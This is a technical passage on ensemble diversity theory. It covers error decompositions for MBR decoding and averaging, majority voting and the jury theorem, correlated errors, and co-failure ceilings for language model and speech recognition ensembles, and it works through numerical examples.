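Krogh and Vedelsby call the spread the ambiguity. It does not depend on *t*, so we can measure it without knowing the correct answers. The proof also works for a weighted average if the weights are positive and add up to 1.

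The spread cannot be negative, so the ensemble's squared error is never larger than the average member's. Krogh and Vedelsby concluded that more ambiguity improves the ensemble as long as the individual errors do not rise. That condition is hard to meet in practice. In one of their tests, they trained five networks to learn a simple function from 200 examples, leaving out a different 40 for each network to make the networks disagree more. The ensemble's error was no lower than when they trained every network on all 200. In other set-ups, leaving out examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

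### Scores from pseudo-references

Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, applied the decomposition to MBR decoding. Each pseudo-reference takes the place of a member, and its "prediction" is the similarity score *u*(*h*, *y*) that it gives to a candidate *h*. The average of these scores, *ū*(*h*), is the candidate's MBR score. The true value is *s*(*h*), the score that a human would give the candidate. Averaging over all candidates as well gives

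$$\underbrace{\mathrm{avg}_h\,(\bar u(h) - s(h))^2}_{\text{error of the MBR scores}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{avg}_{h,y}\,(u(h,y) - s(h))^2}_{\text{"bias"}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{avg}_{h,y}\,(u(h,y) - \bar u(h))^2}_{\text{diversity}}$$

Kamigaito and colleagues use "bias" to mean an average squared error. It includes random scatter in the scores, whereas bias in the usual statistical sense covers only systematic error.

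Suppose a human would give a candidate a score of 0.80, and scoring it against three pseudo-references gives 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. The squared errors are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01, which average 0.0367. The mean score is 0.70, and the squared distances from it are 0.04, 0 and 0.04, which average 0.0267. The squared error of the mean is 0.0367 − 0.0267 = 0.01, which equals (0.70 − 0.80)².

| Scores from the pseudo-references | Average error | Diversity | Error of the mean score |
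|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.0367 | 0.0267 | 0.0100 |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 0.61, 0.61, 0.61 | 0.0361 | 0 | 0.0361 |
| 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.1167 | 0.0267 | 0.0900 |

Three scores of 0.70 have no diversity, but their mean has the same error as the varied set's because the two means are equal. Three scores of 0.61 also have no diversity, and their average error is nearly the same as the varied set's, but their mean is much worse. The last row has the same diversity as the first but nine times the error. So diversity reduces the error of the mean only when the average error of the scores is held fixed.

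Even in the first row, averaging does not improve on the best pseudo-reference, because the scores of 0.70 and 0.90 each have a squared error of 0.01 on their own. Diversity equals the gain over the pseudo-references' average error.

This diversity also differs from self-BLEU diversity because it measures differences in scores, not wording. Each candidate can get the same score from two pseudo-references that share few words, and their difference in wording then adds nothing to this diversity.

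MBR scores with a lower squared error can still lead to a worse choice. Suppose humans would give candidate X 0.80 and candidate Y 0.60. MBR scores of 0.50 and 0.40 have a mean squared error of 0.065 and select X, the better candidate. MBR scores of 0.70 and 0.72 have an error of only 0.012 but select Y. Diversity can also increase without affecting the choice: if the scores from one pseudo-reference are all 0.2 lower than those from the others, diversity goes up but the ranking of the candidates stays the same.

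### Why average error and diversity rise together

Two of Kamigaito and colleagues' theorems limit how large diversity can be. If the average error goes to zero, so does the diversity, because every pseudo-reference must then give every candidate its human score. More generally, diversity can never exceed the average error, because the average error minus the diversity is a square and so cannot be negative. When the pseudo-references and the metric are good, diversity can therefore add little.

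Away from zero, the two quantities share a component, written Ω. It adds up two kinds of variation: how much each pseudo-reference's scores vary between candidates, and how much the pseudo-references differ in their average score. Kamigaito and colleagues take the formulas from a 2005 paper on regression by Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo:

$$\text{average error} = b^2 + \Omega, \qquad \text{diversity} = \Omega - \mathrm{Var}(\bar u)$$

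Here *b* is the gap between the overall average score and the overall average human score, and Var(*ū*) is the variance of the MBR scores across candidates. More scattered scores raise Ω, which raises both quantities.

The formula for diversity is exact, but the formula for average error assumes a constant target, and human scores differ between candidates. For example, if humans and a single pseudo-reference both give two candidates scores of 0 and 1, the average error is 0, but the formula gives 0.25. The full formula for average error adds the variance of the human scores and subtracts twice their covariance with the MBR scores. Ω still appears in the formulas for both error and diversity, so the trade-off remains, but scores that follow human judgement more closely increase the covariance, which lowers the average error without reducing diversity.

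Kamigaito and colleagues use the trade-off to explain some odd results in earlier work, such as BLEU sometimes doing about as well as the neural metric COMET when used as the utility function. A worse metric has larger errors in its scores, but if those errors are also more varied, averaging removes more of them. They add that larger errors do not guarantee more diversity, so anyone using a weak metric should check how varied its errors are.

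### Adding more samples

The decomposition also explains why more samples from one model help, and why the help runs out. Suppose a model's samples are independent draws, and the scores they give a candidate have mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The average error is then (*μ* − *s*)² + *σ*² on expectation, however many samples there are. The expected diversity for *n* samples is *σ*²(1 − 1/*n*), so the expected error of the mean score is

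$$(\mu - s)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Going from 4 to 64 samples raises the expected diversity from 0.75*σ*² to 0.98*σ*². Averaging cancels most of the scatter but leaves the systematic offset (*μ* − *s*)² unchanged.

Kamigaito and colleagues make a more general argument from information theory, which is meant to cover other ways of choosing among samples too. Let *H* be the uncertainty about which of *K* candidates people would choose, and *I* the information that the samples carry about that choice, both in bits. The probability of choosing a different candidate then lies between two limits:

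$$\frac{H - I - 1}{\log_2 K} \;\le\; P(\text{wrong choice}) \;\le\; \frac{H - I}{2}$$

The information *I* is the sum of the information in each sample alone, minus what the samples repeat from each other, plus a term for how the samples depend on each other given the right choice. The last two terms together form the "information-theoretic diversity", which is largest, all else equal, when the samples do not repeat each other.

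*I* can't fall when samples are added, because a selector can always ignore the new samples, so they never remove information. This contradicts one of the theorems, which states that *I* can fall and that a larger sample therefore need not help. The diversity term can fall, and so can the accuracy of a particular rule such as MBR decoding, because it does not use all the information in the samples and the upper limit above holds only for the best possible rule.

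The remaining theorems assume that the samples are independent once we know the right choice. Under this assumption, each new sample adds no more information than the one before it, and both limits fall by smaller and smaller steps. This fits the usual finding that quality levels off as samples accumulate. The assumption can fail even when a model generates its samples independently, a case in which Kamigaito and colleagues consider it natural. For example, a model might nearly always give the right answer on some questions and nearly always give the same wrong answer on others. One wrong sample then makes a second more likely, even for someone who knows the right answer. Samples from one model often depend on each other in this way, which makes quality level off sooner.

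Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues analyze the effect of sample size, without using diversity, in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They show that, under certain assumptions, MBR decoding with *n* pseudo-references approaches the best possible output at a rate of 1/√*n* with high probability, so halving the bound on the gap takes four times as many pseudo-references.

### Tests on translation, summarization and captioning

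Kamigaito and colleagues tested their account on six datasets. Two were translation from English, into German and Russian. Two were summarization, of dialogues (SAMSum) and of news articles (XSum), and two were image captioning (MSCOCO and NoCaps). For each input, one model produced 64 candidates. The same model then produced 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 pseudo-references in one of five ways:

- beam search
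- plain sampling
- top-k sampling, which draws only from the ten most probable tokens
- nucleus sampling, which draws from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability
- epsilon sampling, which excludes tokens with a probability below 0.02

Each dataset has 25 settings. Human scores for every candidate would have been too expensive, so each candidate's similarity to human-written references was used as its score. The same metric was used to choose outputs and to grade them, with COMET for translation and BERTScore for the other tasks.

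They then ranked the 25 settings by output quality and compared that ranking with rankings by diversity, by average error and by the error of the MBR scores. Across the six datasets, the rank correlation with quality averaged 0.46 for diversity, 0.32 for low average error and 0.62 for low error of the MBR scores, which combines the other two. The combination correlated more strongly with quality than either part did, as the decomposition suggests. Ordinary (Pearson) correlations, which also depend on the size of the differences, were only 0.26, 0.20 and 0.31.

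| Dataset | Rank correlation, diversity and quality | Rank correlation, low MBR score error and quality | Quality, 4 pseudo-references | Quality, 64 pseudo-references | Quality, 64 pseudo-references and eight metric versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.46 | 0.76 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 86.1 |
| English to Russian | 0.64 | 0.60 | 87.4 | 87.5 | 87.6 |
| SAMSum | 0.30 | 0.87 | 28.6 | 29.7 | 30.1 |
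| XSum | 0.56 | 0.68 | 54.2 | 56.1 | 56.2 |
| MSCOCO | 0.66 | 0.36 | 54.9 | 56.8 | 56.9 |
| NoCaps | 0.04 | 0.15 | 42.9 | 48.6 | 49.0 |

(The quality columns are for plain sampling.)

The correlation for diversity is probably partly due to sample size. The 25 settings combine five sampling methods with five sample sizes, and both diversity and quality tend to rise with the number of samples. A correlation across all 25 settings does not separate that effect from differences between the methods.

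The methods did show the trade-off between average error and diversity. Plain sampling had the highest average error on every dataset except SAMSum, but it sometimes beat the other methods because its diversity was also higher. Top-k sampling usually had the lowest average error and gained less from diversity. Beam search had the lowest diversity, and how much that mattered depended on the task. In the runs with 64 pseudo-references and one metric version, beam search scored lower than plain sampling on XSum (54.4 against 56.1) but higher on NoCaps (50.2 against 48.6).

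When Kamigaito and colleagues evaluated the outputs with a different metric from the one used to select them, the correlations were weaker but the pattern was similar. They found no consistent relation on NoCaps. They link this to the variety of acceptable captions, since each NoCaps image has ten reference captions.

Kamigaito and colleagues also tried to increase diversity through the metric. They trained eight versions of it that differed only in their random starting values, and averaged their scores. With plain sampling and 64 pseudo-references, this raised quality by 0.1 to 0.4 points but took roughly five to seven times the computing time. With beam search the gain was at most 0.1 points. Diversity rose on the two translation datasets and SAMSum but not on the other three, so it cannot explain the 0.4-point gain on NoCaps. They note that the average error fell in some cases.

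### From several samples to several models

These tests used one generating model per dataset and varied only its samples or the metric. But the decomposition is algebraic, so it holds for any set of scores, including scores from the pooled samples of several ensemble members.

With equally many samples from each member, the diversity of the pool is the average spread within each member's samples plus the spread of the members' average scores around the pool's average. Suppose a human would give a candidate 0.80, and its scores are 0.50 and 0.70 from member 1's samples and 0.80 and 1.00 from member 2's.

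| | Average score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.60 | 0.0400 |
| Member 2 | 0.90 | 0.0100 |
| Mean of the two errors | – | 0.0250 |
| Pool | 0.75 | 0.0025 |

The total diversity is 0.0325, of which 0.0100 is spread within the members and 0.0225 is spread between them. Each member already gains the first part by averaging its own samples. The gain from having two models is only the second part, which equals the difference between the members' mean error and the pool's error.

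Here the pool also beats the better member, because one member's score is too low and the other's is too high. If member 2's average were 0.70 instead, both scores would be too low. The pool's average would be 0.65 and its squared error 0.0225, slightly less than the members' mean squared error of 0.0250 but more than twice member 2's 0.0100. With two equally weighted members, the average beats the better one only if the weaker member errs in the opposite direction, and by less than three times as much as the better one. We cannot tell from diversity alone whether these conditions hold.

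Unequal weights can improve an ensemble. Krogh and Vedelsby showed that with the best weights, a member's error minus its ambiguity is the same for every member that contributes. A member gets a weight of zero if it is too inaccurate or too similar to the others. Finding these weights requires an estimate of each member's error, but the other quantities can be estimated from unlabeled inputs. In their test with five networks, weights chosen this way clearly lowered the ensemble's error.

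The decomposition takes the candidates as given and describes only how accurately MBR decoding scores them. A second model can also help by producing a better output than any from the first, even if the scores are no more accurate. Kamigaito and colleagues list this omission among the limitations of their analysis and use the information-theoretic argument to cover the candidates.

### Diversity as one term among several

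Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended the decomposition from squared error to a whole family of losses (a loss is a formula for how bad a prediction is). They also averaged over training runs, since the same kind of model ends up slightly different each time. Apart from noise in the data that no model can predict, the expected loss of the ensemble is

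$$\text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}$$

Bias is how far a model's typical prediction is from the best possible one, and variance is how much its predictions change from run to run. Diversity is always subtracted in the formula for the ensemble's loss, but increasing it lowers the loss only if bias and variance stay the same, and most changes to the members affect all three. Wood and colleagues therefore argue for treating diversity as part of a three-way trade-off rather than maximising it.

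Their experiments include both situations. When they added more decision trees of the same kind to an ensemble, the average bias and variance did not change, so the whole improvement came from diversity. When they compared ensembles of small and larger neural networks on handwritten digits, the small networks were much more diverse, but the ensembles of larger networks performed better because each network was better individually.

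If all members come from the same family, their typical predictions are the same, so the ensemble has the same bias as its members and averaging only reduces variance. Similarly, when the members are samples from one model, the offset (*μ* − *s*)² stays however many samples there are. Combining models from different families makes the ensemble's bias lower than the members' average bias. This is a reason to prefer a different model over another copy of the same one, but the comparison is again with the average member.

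For the decomposition to hold with a diversity term that can be computed without correct answers, the members must be combined in a way that matches the loss. Squared error requires the ordinary average. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, penalises low probability on the correct token and requires a geometric average of the probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question, the rescaled geometric average of 0.70 and 0.97 is 0.897, while the ordinary average is 0.835.

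Language model ensembles usually take the ordinary average of their members' next-word probabilities. Wood and colleagues show that the cross-entropy of this average is never higher than the members' mean cross-entropy, but the size of the gain depends on the correct answer. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and two models give the first one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Averaging lowers the cross-entropy, relative to the members' mean, by 0.04 if the first token is correct and by 0.29 if the second is, although the models disagree by the same amount in both cases.

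### Why right-or-wrong answers break the identity

The relation breaks down further for 0/1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Suppose three members vote A, A and B, so the ensemble answers A.

| Correct answer | Average member error | Ensemble error | Gain over the mean member |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 1 | −1/3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The votes are the same in every row, so every measure that uses only the outputs has the same value, yet the gain can be positive, negative or zero. Wood and colleagues prove that under 0/1 loss, the difference between the average member's error and the ensemble's depends on the correct answer, whatever rule combines the members. They can still define a "diversity effect" as this difference, but this is the same as the gain over the mean member, and it can be negative.

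Self-consistency is MBR decoding with an exact-match utility, so the decomposition of squared error also holds there, but for the vote share rather than the answer. In the example, A has a vote share of 2/3. If A is wrong, its true score is 0, the average squared error of the individual votes is 2/3, the diversity is 2/9, and the squared error of the vote share is 4/9. The vote share therefore has a lower squared error than the average single vote, but the ensemble still returns the wrong answer.

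### Word-by-word voting in speech recognition

Speech recognition falls between these cases because a transcript can be partly right. In *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates*, Fiscus introduced ROVER, a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that aligns the transcripts of several recognisers and votes on each word. Fiscus reported that in many cases the combined transcript had a lower error rate than the best individual recogniser.

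Audhkhasi, Zavou and colleagues (2014), in *Theoretical analysis of diversity in an ensemble of automatic speech recognition systems*, derived a version of the decomposition for ROVER. It uses the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct transcript:

$$\text{WER of ROVER} \approx \text{average WER of the systems} - \text{average WER of the systems against ROVER's output}$$

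The last term is their measure of diversity. It shows how far each system's output departs from ROVER's, which serves as the reference in place of a human transcript.

Suppose the speaker said "the cat sat down", and three systems produce "the cat sat town", "the bat sat down" and "a cat sat down". Each has one wrong word in four, an error rate of 0.25. ROVER's voting recovers the correct sentence. Each system also differs from ROVER's output by one word in four, so the diversity is 0.25. The average error minus the diversity is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, which is the error rate of ROVER's output.

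If two systems instead produce "the bat sat down" and the third produces the correct sentence, the average error rate is 0.167. ROVER outputs "bat", and the systems' average distance from its output is 0.083. The formula gives an error rate of 0.083 for ROVER's output, but the actual rate is 0.25.

When errors are counted in words, the formula never overestimates ROVER's error, because each word a system gets wrong must differ either between the system and ROVER or between ROVER and the truth. For simple word substitutions, the formula is exact wherever the vote is right or all systems give the same wrong word. It underestimates the error wherever a wrong word wins a divided vote. In an earlier poster, Audhkhasi (2013) presented the relation as an upper limit on ROVER's error, with additional constants. An upper limit needs these constants because the formula alone gives a lower limit.

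In *Empirical link between hypothesis diversity and fusion performance in an ensemble*, the same group transcribed the first US presidential debate of 2012 with several speech recognisers and combined lists of each system's most likely transcripts. The error rate of the combined transcript fell significantly as the lists became more diverse. They measured diversity as the average word error rate between pairs of transcripts. Like self-BLEU diversity, this measure goes up when one of the recognisers gets worse.

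## Theory: voting, shared errors and unequal members

Whether a vote gains anything depends on which answers are correct, so the theory of voting uses the members' records of right and wrong answers rather than the spread of their scores. In most of its results, a vote counts as right only when more than half of the members are right.

### Independent voters

The Condorcet jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, describes *M* voters who answer a question with two options. *M* is odd, each voter is right with probability *p*, and the voters err independently. The majority is then right with probability

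$$P = \sum_{k=(M+1)/2}^{M} \binom{M}{k} p^k (1-p)^{M-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are correct. Three voters with accuracy 0.80 are all correct with probability 0.512, and exactly two are correct with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the vote's accuracy is 0.896. With five such voters it is 0.942. If *p* is above 0.5, the vote's accuracy approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, and 101 voters with accuracy 0.60 reach about 0.98. If *p* is below 0.5, the vote is less accurate than a single voter. For example, three voters with accuracy 0.40 reach 0.352.

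With more than two options, a correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among the other options. Language models that answer incorrectly often choose the same wrong option, however. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models answered questions on Colombian law, and the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

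The errors of real ensemble members are also far from independent. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) cites the jury theorem to justify a vote among three classifiers of speakers at city council meetings. The classifiers score 0.847, 0.867 and 0.852, and their vote scores 0.877. The theorem predicts a score of 0.943 if their errors were independent, so the vote's gain over the best classifier was about an eighth of the predicted gain. All three run the same underlying model on different inputs, and only 24% to 30% of each one's errors are unique to it.

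### How good the weaker members must be

When members differ in accuracy, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best member, even if their errors are independent. For example, if one model has an accuracy of 0.90 and two have 0.60, all three are right with probability 0.324, the strong model and exactly one weak model with probability 0.432, and only the two weak models with probability 0.036. The vote is therefore right with probability 0.792, compared with 0.90 for the strong model alone.

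| Members | Vote | Gain over the mean member | Gain over the best member | Mean disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.896 | +0.096 | +0.096 | 0.32 |
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.792 | +0.092 | −0.108 | 0.44 |

The members of the unequal group disagree more, and consensus has nearly the same gain over the mean member, but it scores almost 11 points below the group's best member.

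With three members, the vote differs from the strongest member only when the other two outvote it. This rescues a question if the strongest member is wrong and the other two are right, and harms one if the strongest is right and the other two are wrong. The gain over the strongest member is the rescue rate minus the harm rate, whether or not the errors are independent. Kim compared the two rates for every group of three in pools of 20 to 30 language models. Harm was on average 2.7 to 3.9 times as common as rescue, depending on the benchmark.

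For independent errors, let the strongest member have accuracy *p* and the other two accuracy *q*. The vote helps when rescue exceeds harm:

$$(1-p)\,q^2 > p\,(1-q)^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^2 > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

When the stronger model's accuracy is 0.90, the right-hand side is 9, so *q*/(1 − *q*) must exceed 3 and each weaker member's accuracy must exceed 0.75. This threshold is 0.67 when the stronger model's accuracy is 0.80, 0.81 when it is 0.95, and 0.91 when it is 0.99.

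Weighting the votes avoids the loss. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that the best rule for independent voters on a balanced two-option question gives each voter a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its accuracy. A model at 0.90 gets a weight of 2.20 and a model at 0.60 gets 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker models in agreement to outvote the strong one. Two equally accurate partners can outvote the 0.90 model only if each is above 0.75, the same accuracy they need for a plain majority vote to beat that model alone. Unlike a plain vote, this rule needs an estimate of every member's accuracy.

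Turkmen and colleagues also prove that if errors are independent and every member is better than chance, the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate members. Diversity plays no separate role in this case, because the accuracies of two independent members determine how often they disagree. Any case for choosing members by diversity therefore has to rely on dependence between their errors.

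### Shared errors

Correlated errors between the weaker members raise the accuracy they need for voting to help. Suppose a strong model has an accuracy of 0.90 and errs independently of its two partners, which each have an accuracy of 0.80 and an error correlation φ of 0.3 with each other. Compared with independent partners, they are both right on 0.688 of the questions instead of 0.640, and both wrong on 0.088 instead of 0.040. Their shared successes help only on the 10% of questions that the strong model gets wrong, while their shared failures do harm on the other 90%. The share of questions where the vote corrects the strong model therefore rises only from 0.064 to 0.069, while the share where it overturns a correct answer rises from 0.036 to 0.079. A gain of 2.8 points over the strong model becomes a loss of 1.0, and the partners would each need an accuracy of about 0.82 for the vote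 to break even.

In larger pools, shared errors limit how much each new member adds. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among *N* members with accuracy *p* and average error correlation ρ:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr) \;\longrightarrow\; p(1-p)\rho$$

As a pool of independent voters grows, the variance of the share of correct votes shrinks to zero. If each voter is correct with probability *p* > 1/2, the majority of a large enough pool is therefore almost always correct. If the voters have a positive pairwise correlation ρ, the variance instead approaches *p*(1 − *p*)ρ. With ρ = 0.25, it never falls below the variance for four independent voters, however many members the pool has.

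Turning this into an error rate requires a model of how errors occur together. Turkmen and colleagues use a one-factor Gaussian model, in which member *j* has a hidden score on each question:

$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

*U* is how easy the question is for all members and ξⱼ is member *j*'s own luck, both standard normal. The member fails when its score falls below a threshold τ, chosen so that its error rate is ε. ρ is now the latent (tetrachoric) correlation, which is larger than φ for the same data.

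For any one question, *U* is the same for everyone, so the remaining errors are independent. In an endless pool, the share of members that fail then equals the probability that a single member fails given *U*. This share exceeds one half exactly when √ρ *U* is below τ. Write Φ(*x*) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, so that τ = Φ⁻¹(ε). The error rate of the endless vote is

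$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

For an error rate of 0.20 and a latent correlation of 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.20) is −0.84. Dividing by √0.5 gives −1.19, so the floor is Φ(−1.19), or about 0.12.

| Latent correlation | Error of an endless vote, each member's error 0.20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.20 |

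Three independent members have a majority-vote error of 0.104, which is lower than the error of an unlimited pool with a latent correlation of 0.5. Three members with that correlation have an error of 0.16, about halfway from the single-member error of 0.20 to the error of the unlimited pool. Majority voting is the best possible way to combine the answers here, because the members are equally accurate and equally correlated, and the model is symmetric between the two options.

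Turkmen and colleagues fitted the Gaussian model, with a separate correlation for each pair, to twelve language models on medical exam questions that they had converted to true-or-false form. The average latent correlation was 0.55, and the number of models that failed at once in simulation closely matched the actual number. On film reviews, which the models classified with 91% to 96% accuracy, the average correlation was 0.90. At that correlation, voting among members with an error rate of 0.06 could not reduce the error rate below about 0.05.

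In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small language models scored 89.61% at judging whether answers were correct, only 0.06 points above the best single judge. The paper concludes that voting reduces error only when members err independently. That is too strong, since voting cuts error from 0.20 to 0.12 in the table above even though the voters are dependent.

A majority may be the wrong threshold if the correlation between members' errors depends on the correct answer. For example, models checking code might often miss the same bugs but rarely raise the same false alarm. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) lets correlations differ in this way and finds that this can change the number of votes that minimises the expected loss. The best number also depends on which mistake is worse.

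### The three-member identity

For three members, we can calculate the vote's gain exactly from a few counts. Let *B* be the accuracy of the best member, *D* the mean double-fault rate over the three pairs, and β the co-failure rate.

A question that exactly two members fail counts once in the three double-fault rates, because only one pair fails it. A question that all three members fail counts three times. So

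$$3D = (\text{exactly two fail}) + 3\beta$$

The vote loses a question when two or three members fail it, so its error rate is the share that exactly two fail plus β. Substituting gives 3*D* − 2β, and the gain over the best member is

$$\text{gain} = 1 - B - 3D + 2\beta$$

For the models with accuracies of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.60, the pairs' double-fault rates are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16, so 3*D* is 0.24. The co-failure rate is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.016. The gain is 1 − 0.90 − 0.24 + 0.032 = −0.108, as before.

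The positive sign on β means that, for a fixed *D*, an ensemble gains more from voting when its members fail together. A question counts as one loss for the vote whether two or three members fail it, so a given amount of pairwise overlap does less damage when it falls on the same few questions.

Kim traces the identity to earlier work on majority voting and warns that, because *D* enters the gain with a coefficient of −3, a negative correlation between the double-fault rate and the gain partly follows from the formula. Finding this correlation in data is therefore weak evidence that double faults predict anything beyond what the formula already implies.

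The identity assumes that two wrong answers always outvote one right answer. In a plurality vote, the two wrong answers may differ, which leaves a three-way tie. Breaking such ties in favour of the strongest member would give the right answer whenever that member is right.

### Good and bad diversity

An identity for ensembles of any odd size separates dissent that goes with a gain from dissent that goes with a loss. Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, compare the vote's error with the members' average error on each question. If the vote is right, its error is 0 and the average member error is the share of members who dissent. The vote is better than the average member by exactly that share. If the vote is wrong on a two-option question, its error is 1 and the dissenters are the members who are right, so the vote is worse than the average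 member by the dissenting share. Averaging over all questions gives

$$\text{vote error} = \text{average member error} - \underbrace{\text{dissent where the vote is right}}_{\text{good diversity}} + \underbrace{\text{dissent where the vote is wrong}}_{\text{bad diversity}}$$

With two options, members who disagree with a wrong majority have the right answer but are outvoted, so their votes don't improve the result. With more than two options, some of those members may also be wrong, but the formula still holds if bad diversity counts only the members who are right.

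Majority voting among three members with accuracy 0.60 can have an accuracy from 0.40 to 0.90, depending on how their correct answers overlap. In the best case, which Brown and Kuncheva call the pattern of success, exactly two members are right on 90% of the questions and none on the other 10%. In the worst case, the pattern of failure, exactly one member is right on 60% of the questions and all three on the other 40%.

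| Three members at 0.60 | Good diversity | Bad diversity | Vote accuracy | Error correlation φ | Co-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of success | 0.300 | 0 | 0.900 | −0.25 | 0.100 |
| Independent errors | 0.144 | 0.096 | 0.648 | 0 | 0.064 |
| Pattern of failure | 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | +0.17 | 0 |

An ensemble of *T* members needs at least (*T* + 1)/2 correct votes to answer a question correctly, so its accuracy can be at most 2*T*/(*T* + 1) times the members' mean accuracy. For three members the factor is 1.5, so a mean accuracy of 0.60 can rise to at most 0.90. By the same argument, the ensemble's error rate can be at most the same factor times the members' mean error rate, which is always less than double.

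Voting can therefore do better with dependent members than with independent ones. *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues) shows that dependent classifiers can improve dramatically on their individual accuracy. *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp, 2003) shows that the largest improvement requires the same negative dependence between all pairs, and that negative dependence in general helps but has no simple relation to accuracy. However, *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors* (Ruta and Gabrys, 2002) considers negatively correlated classifiers very unlikely in real problems. The variance formula above also limits negative correlation in large pools. A variance cannot be negative, so the average correlation among *N* equally accurate members cannot be below −1/(*N* − 1),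 which is −0.11 for ten members.

Good diversity can increase without making the vote more accurate. If one member switches from right to wrong on a question that the majority still answers correctly, good diversity and the average member error rise by the same amount, and the vote's error does not change. The same thing happened on a larger scale in a simulation by Brown and Kuncheva, who drew ensembles of 1 to 1,001 simple classifiers from two pools, one barely better than chance and one they had selected for accuracy. Ensembles from the weaker pool reached higher values of both good and bad diversity and improved more on their average member, but their error never got as low as that of ensembles from the better pool.

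We cannot measure good and bad diversity separately without the correct answers. For three members, the two add up to half the mean disagreement rate. A high disagreement rate could thus come from good diversity alone, bad diversity alone, or any mixture of the two.

### The co-failure ceiling

A method that picks one of the members' answers cannot score above 1 − β, the oracle's accuracy, because every member answers the co-failure questions incorrectly. Chen notes that this limit predates language models and appears in Kuncheva's textbook on combining classifiers.

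The proof covers plain and weighted votes, routers (which choose one model for each question) and cascades (which try a cheap model first and pass difficult questions to a stronger one). It does not cover methods that write a new answer after reading the members' answers, since the new answer may be right when all of theirs were wrong. Next-word averaging can exceed the limit for the same reason. β must also be computed from the same answers the method uses. If each member draws ten samples, β is the share of questions on which every sample from every member is wrong, which can be much lower than the share computed from one answer per member.

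The oracle's gain over the best member is the share of questions that the best member fails, minus β. Chen points out that a low β shows only that combining models could help, not that it will. In the test on Colombian law, at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the best model scored 90.5%. The majority vote scored 84.3%, about 14 points below the oracle and 6 points below the best model.

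A majority vote reaches the ceiling only if a majority is right whenever at least one member is right. The pattern of success meets this condition, so its vote accuracy and ceiling are both 0.90. The pattern of failure has a ceiling of 1.00 but a vote accuracy of 0.40, because only one member is right on most questions.

### Why pairwise statistics cannot determine the co-failure rate

The earlier pools X and Y show that β can't be calculated from the errors of single models and pairs alone. Each pool has three models with 50% accuracy and pairwise independent errors, but the number of wrong models is always even in X and always odd in Y. As a result, β is 0 in X and 0.25 in Y, and the majority vote scores 0.25 in X and 0.75 in Y. Chen extends the example to larger pools by adding the same independent models to each. The pools also differ in their kind of diversity, since members dissent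 equally often in both, but all the dissent is bad in X and good in Y.

The result also holds for models that do not guess. Any three models have eight possible combinations of right and wrong. Suppose a small amount δ is added to the probability of each combination with an odd number of wrong models and subtracted from each combination with an even number. Each cell in a pair's table is the sum of two combinations that differ only in the third model, so one gains δ, the other loses it, and the table stays the same. But β rises by δ and the vote's accuracy rises by 2δ, as follows from the three-member identity. Three pairwise independent models with accuracy 0.80 can therefore have a co-failure rate anywhere from 0 to 0.04 and a vote accuracy from 0.88 to 0.96.

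Large pools can differ in a more realistic way. Chen considers a common shock, where every member fails on some questions and the members err independently on the rest. Suppose the shock affects 5% of questions and each member's error rate on the others is 0.158. Each member then has an accuracy of 0.80, and each pair has a φ of 0.21. A Gaussian model with a latent correlation of about 0.38 gives the same accuracy and φ.

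| Endless pool, accuracy 0.80, φ = 0.21 | Common shock | Gaussian model |
|---|---|---|
| Co-failure rate | 0.05 | 0 |
| Error of the majority vote | 0.05 | 0.085 |

In the Gaussian model, each member keeps some chance of success on even the hardest question, so with enough members at least one is always right. The vote is still worse in this model, because more than half of the members fail on many questions.

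Chen proves that if errors contain a common shock, a Gaussian model fitted to pairs of models will underestimate how often all the models fail together, by a factor that grows without limit as the pool grows. On competition maths problems, the factor was 1.0 for two models, where the fit is exact by construction, and about 2.5 for 67. This is consistent with the good fit that Turkmen and colleagues found, because their pool had only twelve models and their questions were true or false. Guessing gets half of such questions right, so it is rare for every model to fail.

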